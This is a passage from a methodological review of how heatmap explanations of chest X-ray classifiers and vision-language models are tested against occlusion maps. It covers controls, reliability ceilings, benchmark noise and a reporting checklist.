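A *swapped-image control* can test for this by comparing the attention map for each X-ray with the occlusion map for a different one. If the correlation is still about 0.137, the two maps agree only on where X-rays in general have content. Shuffling the patches at random is a weaker control because it also destroys the layout that X-rays share, which makes the average correlation zero almost automatically.

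The danger is real for chest X-rays, which all show the same anatomy in roughly the same place. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026; not the Qiu who worked on OCCLUSION+) measured how much position alone contributes to a different score, the overlap between a heatmap and a radiologist's box. As a control, Qiu turned each heatmap into a box and moved it to the centre of the image or to a random place, keeping its size. For an enlarged heart, the moved box hit the target every time. Grad-CAM and CAM beat the moved boxes on only two to four of the seven other findings, depending on the classifier and the measure of overlap. In another data set, a separate group of radiologists beat the same control on four to seven findings.

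### The missing positive control

A low coefficient could mean that the heatmap is bad or that the test gives every heatmap a low score. Running the same test on a *positive control*, a map that should do well, helps to distinguish the two. Sadanandan and Behzadan used Grad-CAM maps from two classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50. They report that both pass all three parts of the audit, including patch occlusion.

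However, the table of occlusion correlations has no row for either classifier. For DenseNet, the results section reports only that it passed the tests against radiologists' annotations and the insertion test. The paper therefore doesn't show how strongly a good heatmap would correlate with occlusion.

Qiu has since run this comparison on three classifiers. Like the audit, it used a 16 by 16 grid, and it filled each patch with the image's average colour. The X-rays came from ChestX-ray14 and had 984 annotated boxes. The table gives the average rank correlation with the occlusion map. PACE, Qiu's own method, multiplies a CAM map by a map of how unusual each patch looks compared with other X-rays.

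| Classifier | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.223 | 0.205 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.105 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.192 | 0.177 | 0.145 |

On a second data set, Grad-CAM's correlation with occlusion averaged 0.197 and was positive for 86% of the boxes. That average is close to the roughly 0.25 that the original Grad-CAM paper reported for everyday photographs, so a coefficient of about 0.2 seems normal for a decent heatmap of a classifier. By that standard, −0.098 is clearly poor, though the gap is smaller than it would be if good maps scored 0.9.

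The PACE column helps check the test itself, because PACE gets its information about unusual patches from a second network that the classifier does not use. PACE should therefore score lower on a test of faithfulness, and it did on all three classifiers. Yet it agreed best with the radiologists on the loosest measure of overlap, with 64% of boxes compared with 53% for CAM and 57% for Grad-CAM. So the occlusion comparison can distinguish a map that describes the classifier from one that only locates the disease.

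Qiu's measurements are the first for this control, although Qiu presents them as a replication of the audit's controls. Qiu quotes 0.209 as the audit's correlation for DenseNet, but in the audit that figure is the share of DenseNet's Grad-CAM map that lies inside the radiologists' outlines. Its similarity to Qiu's 0.205 is a coincidence.

They still leave a gap, because a classifier with Grad-CAM differs from MedGemma with attention in both the model and the method. Ideally, the control would use the same model. The benchmark by Xiong and colleagues comes close, since MedGemma is one of the six models tested. It contains X-rays in which repainting the annotated region flipped the answer. Averaged over the models, attention rollout overlapped this region by less than 3% in all three data sets, while occlusion overlapped it by 14% to 22%, so occlusion detected something in these models that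 rollout missed. A single attention head reached 7% to 16%, so much depends on how one combines the attention weights. The audit averaged them over all heads and 11 layers, which could hide a few informative heads among many uninformative ones.

### The audit's evidence from radiologists' annotations

Besides using occlusion, Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how much of the most attended area fell inside the radiologists' boxes on PadChest. For the original MedGemma the figure was 0.037, compared with 0.042 for boxes shifted to one side and 0.052 for random boxes far away. The pattern was the same for the fine-tuned versions and for other choices of layers. Unlike occlusion, this measurement needs no fill, and it is strong evidence that the attention doesn't single out the finding.

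The comparison with radiologists' pixel-by-pixel outlines, on 643 cases from the CheXlocalize collection, is weaker evidence than it first appears. No heatmap from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its total inside the outline, but DenseNet's Grad-CAM, the positive control, had only 20.9%, slightly less than the 21.4% for the fully fine-tuned MedGemma's attention. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, compared with 44% to 51% for MedGemma's gradient-weighted attention. Rollout, Winsor-CAM and Qwen3-VL clearly failed, but results for the rest were mixed, so the comparison doesn't show the classifier passing where every vision-language model fails.

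The insertion test has a similar problem. Revealing an X-ray in the order given by DenseNet's heatmap raised the area under the score curve by 0.024 compared with a random order. For the vision-language models, the difference was at most 0.024 in either direction.

A faithful heatmap can miss the radiologist's box, so comparing how much of each map lies in the box is more informative. For the original MedGemma, the box contained 14.8% of the occlusion map and 8.7% of the attention map, so the answer depended on the annotated area more than the attention map would indicate. For Qwen3-VL, the shares were 3.1% and 19.8%, so someone who judged it by its attention would overestimate how much it relies on that area.

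The effect of occlusion can also depend heavily on the data set. CheXagent, a model built for chest X-rays, doesn't provide the attention weights needed for a heatmap, so Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how much more the answer margin changed when they hid the radiologist's box than when they hid a random region of the same size. On PadChest the difference was 0.038, with an interval that includes zero. On VinDr-CXR it was 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with a blur. The larger effect with the blur is good evidence that the grey fill did not create the result.

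### How high could the correlation be?

A comparison should also estimate the highest correlation another method could reach, because the occlusion map contains errors of its own. To do this, one can make two occlusion maps of the same image, with different fills or with the grid shifted by half a patch, and correlate them. If they correlate at 0.6, even a perfect method would correlate at only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.6) with either map, by the same rule that applied to repeated runs of LIME.

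If each map consists of a common part and an error, and the errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between the two maps equals the square of each map's correlation with the common part. So if the two maps correlate at 0.6, another attribution method that matched the common part exactly would correlate with each map at √0.6, or about 0.77.

The ceiling changes how good a score of 0.20 is, which is about what Grad-CAM achieved on Qiu's DenseNet:

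| Correlation between two occlusion maps | Score of a perfect rival | 0.20 as a share of that score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 26% |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 63% |

Grad-CAM misses most of what the occlusion maps have in common in the first row but captures a good part of it in the last row, where the main weakness is the occlusion reference.

The calculated ceiling assumes that the two maps have independent errors. Black and grey squares both add straight edges, so their maps share some error and agree more than they should, which makes the ceiling too high. A blur or a generated fill has less in common with these squares, so pairing a grey square with a generated fill gives a more accurate estimate. The shifted grid checks whether the result depends on where the patches fall, but it can't reveal error caused by the fill.

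Independent errors shrink a correlation towards zero but don't reverse its sign. An unreliable occlusion map could therefore explain why the audit's coefficients are small, but not why they are consistently negative on PadChest. A negative value needs a systematic cause, such as attention sinks or a fill that disturbs the model most where attention is low.

### Near-zero scores in a benchmark of 13 methods

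Random error may well explain the results of another study, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026). It compared 13 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and seven networks that use attention, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of its measures, the *faithfulness correlation*, hides a random set of 224 pixels and records the score drop, 20 times for each photograph. It then correlates the 20 drops with the attribution values of the hidden pixels.

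The averages for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and +0.085. Occlusion did no better than the rest, with averages from −0.024 to +0.050. A statistical test across the eight networks gave no evidence that any method differed from the others (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues attribute the near-zero values to the noise inherent in occlusion-based measures.

The settings account for much of that noise. The correlation between two unrelated lists of 20 numbers has a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23. Nishankar and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 across photographs, so the scores of single photographs vary about as much as they would by chance. The 224 pixels are scattered over the picture and make up only 0.4% of it, so hiding them barely changes the model's score. A patch from a 16 by 16 grid contains almost as many pixels, 196, but they are adjacent,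 so hiding them can remove an eye. The benchmark also makes all attribution values positive before scoring them, so an occlusion map loses points for correctly marking a patch as evidence *against* the label.

Averaging over 1,000 photographs should reduce the random error to less than 0.01, which makes values such as −0.072 and +0.085 puzzling. The benchmark used a fixed random seed. If it therefore hid the same pixels in every photograph, the errors would not average out.

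A second measure in the benchmark hides 448 pixels at a time and produced larger values. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on the ResNet-50 but −0.093 on MaxViT-S, a transformer. Occlusion scored 0.160 on the ResNet-50 and −0.045 on Swin-B, another transformer. Nishankar and colleagues treat these results as inconclusive because the differences between methods narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. They also limit their finding about the faithfulness correlation to the settings they used. That finding is a good reason not to rely on 20 random deletions, but it is weak evidence about a test that hides every patch in turn.

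### Other tests of attention

Several other studies from 2026 tested attention in vision-language models without using an occlusion map as the reference. *AnswerMap* describes two such tests. In the first, the model points to an object named in the question, and a good map should have a high value at that spot. The score is the probability that the map ranks this spot above a random one, so 0.5 is chance. The second test greys out the 12.5% of the image with the highest values and counts how many correct answers change. These are the results for a small version of Qwen3-VL:

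| Map | Score at the model's own point | Answers changed by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 0.656 | 36.8% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% |

AnswerMap, the method the paper proposes, gives the model one horizontal or vertical strip of the image at a time and prompts it to say whether the object is in the strip. This measures whether a strip is sufficient for a "yes", while occlusion measures whether a patch is necessary for one.

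Attention's poor score in the first test supports the audit, because that test hides nothing and so needs no fill. But in the second test, the region picked by the best layer's attention changed more than twice as many answers as a random region did. Attention also scored 0.634 in the pointing test on a larger version of Qwen3-VL, well above chance. As in the audit, the result depends on the model and the data.

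Other studies found that the patches with the most attention can matter a great deal as a group. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of models and found almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated the attention was and whether an answer was correct. Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. Judging those losses requires knowing how much accuracy the models lose when a random 30% of patches is masked.

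*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) includes this kind of control. Its model has a component called a visual grounder, which selects the relevant parts of the image. Masking the regions the grounder attended to most reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%. Attention can therefore identify important regions, at least in a model designed to select them.

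These group deletions don't contradict the low correlations with single drops, because single drops can miss redundant evidence. A study that finds a low correlation should therefore also delete the highest-valued patches together and compare the result with deleting the same number of random patches.

### What a study needs to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that uses attribution maps. It covers the output explained, the size of the regions, the reference, the random seeds and the known weaknesses of the method, among other things. For a comparison with occlusion, readers need at least the following:

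- **The score.** Whether the drops are in logits, probabilities or answer margins, and whether the other method explains the same quantity.
- **The regions.** The patch size and stride, and how the study converted the other map to the same patches. For attention, this includes the layers and heads and how it combined them.
- **The signs.** Whether the drops and the other method's values are signed or absolute.
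- **The fill.** The exact fill, and the coefficients for at least one very different fill. "The sign did not change" is not enough.
- **The size of the drops.** How far the score falls for the most important patch in a typical image, and how often the model gives the same answer without the image.
- **The spread.** The distribution of coefficients over the images as well as their average, and the number of images left out because all their drops were equal.
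- **A swapped-image control.** The correlation between each attribution map and the occlusion map of a different image.
- **A positive control.** The result of the same test for a map that should do well, preferably on the same model.
- **A ceiling.** The correlation between occlusion maps made with different fills and shifted grids. With 16 by 16 patches, two fills and one grid shifted by half a patch take about 740 runs per image.
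- **A group deletion.** The effect of hiding the highest-ranked patches together, compared with a random group of the same size.
- **A second data set.** MedGemma's coefficients changed sign between PadChest and VinDr-CXR, and no interval calculated from PadChest alone could have shown this.
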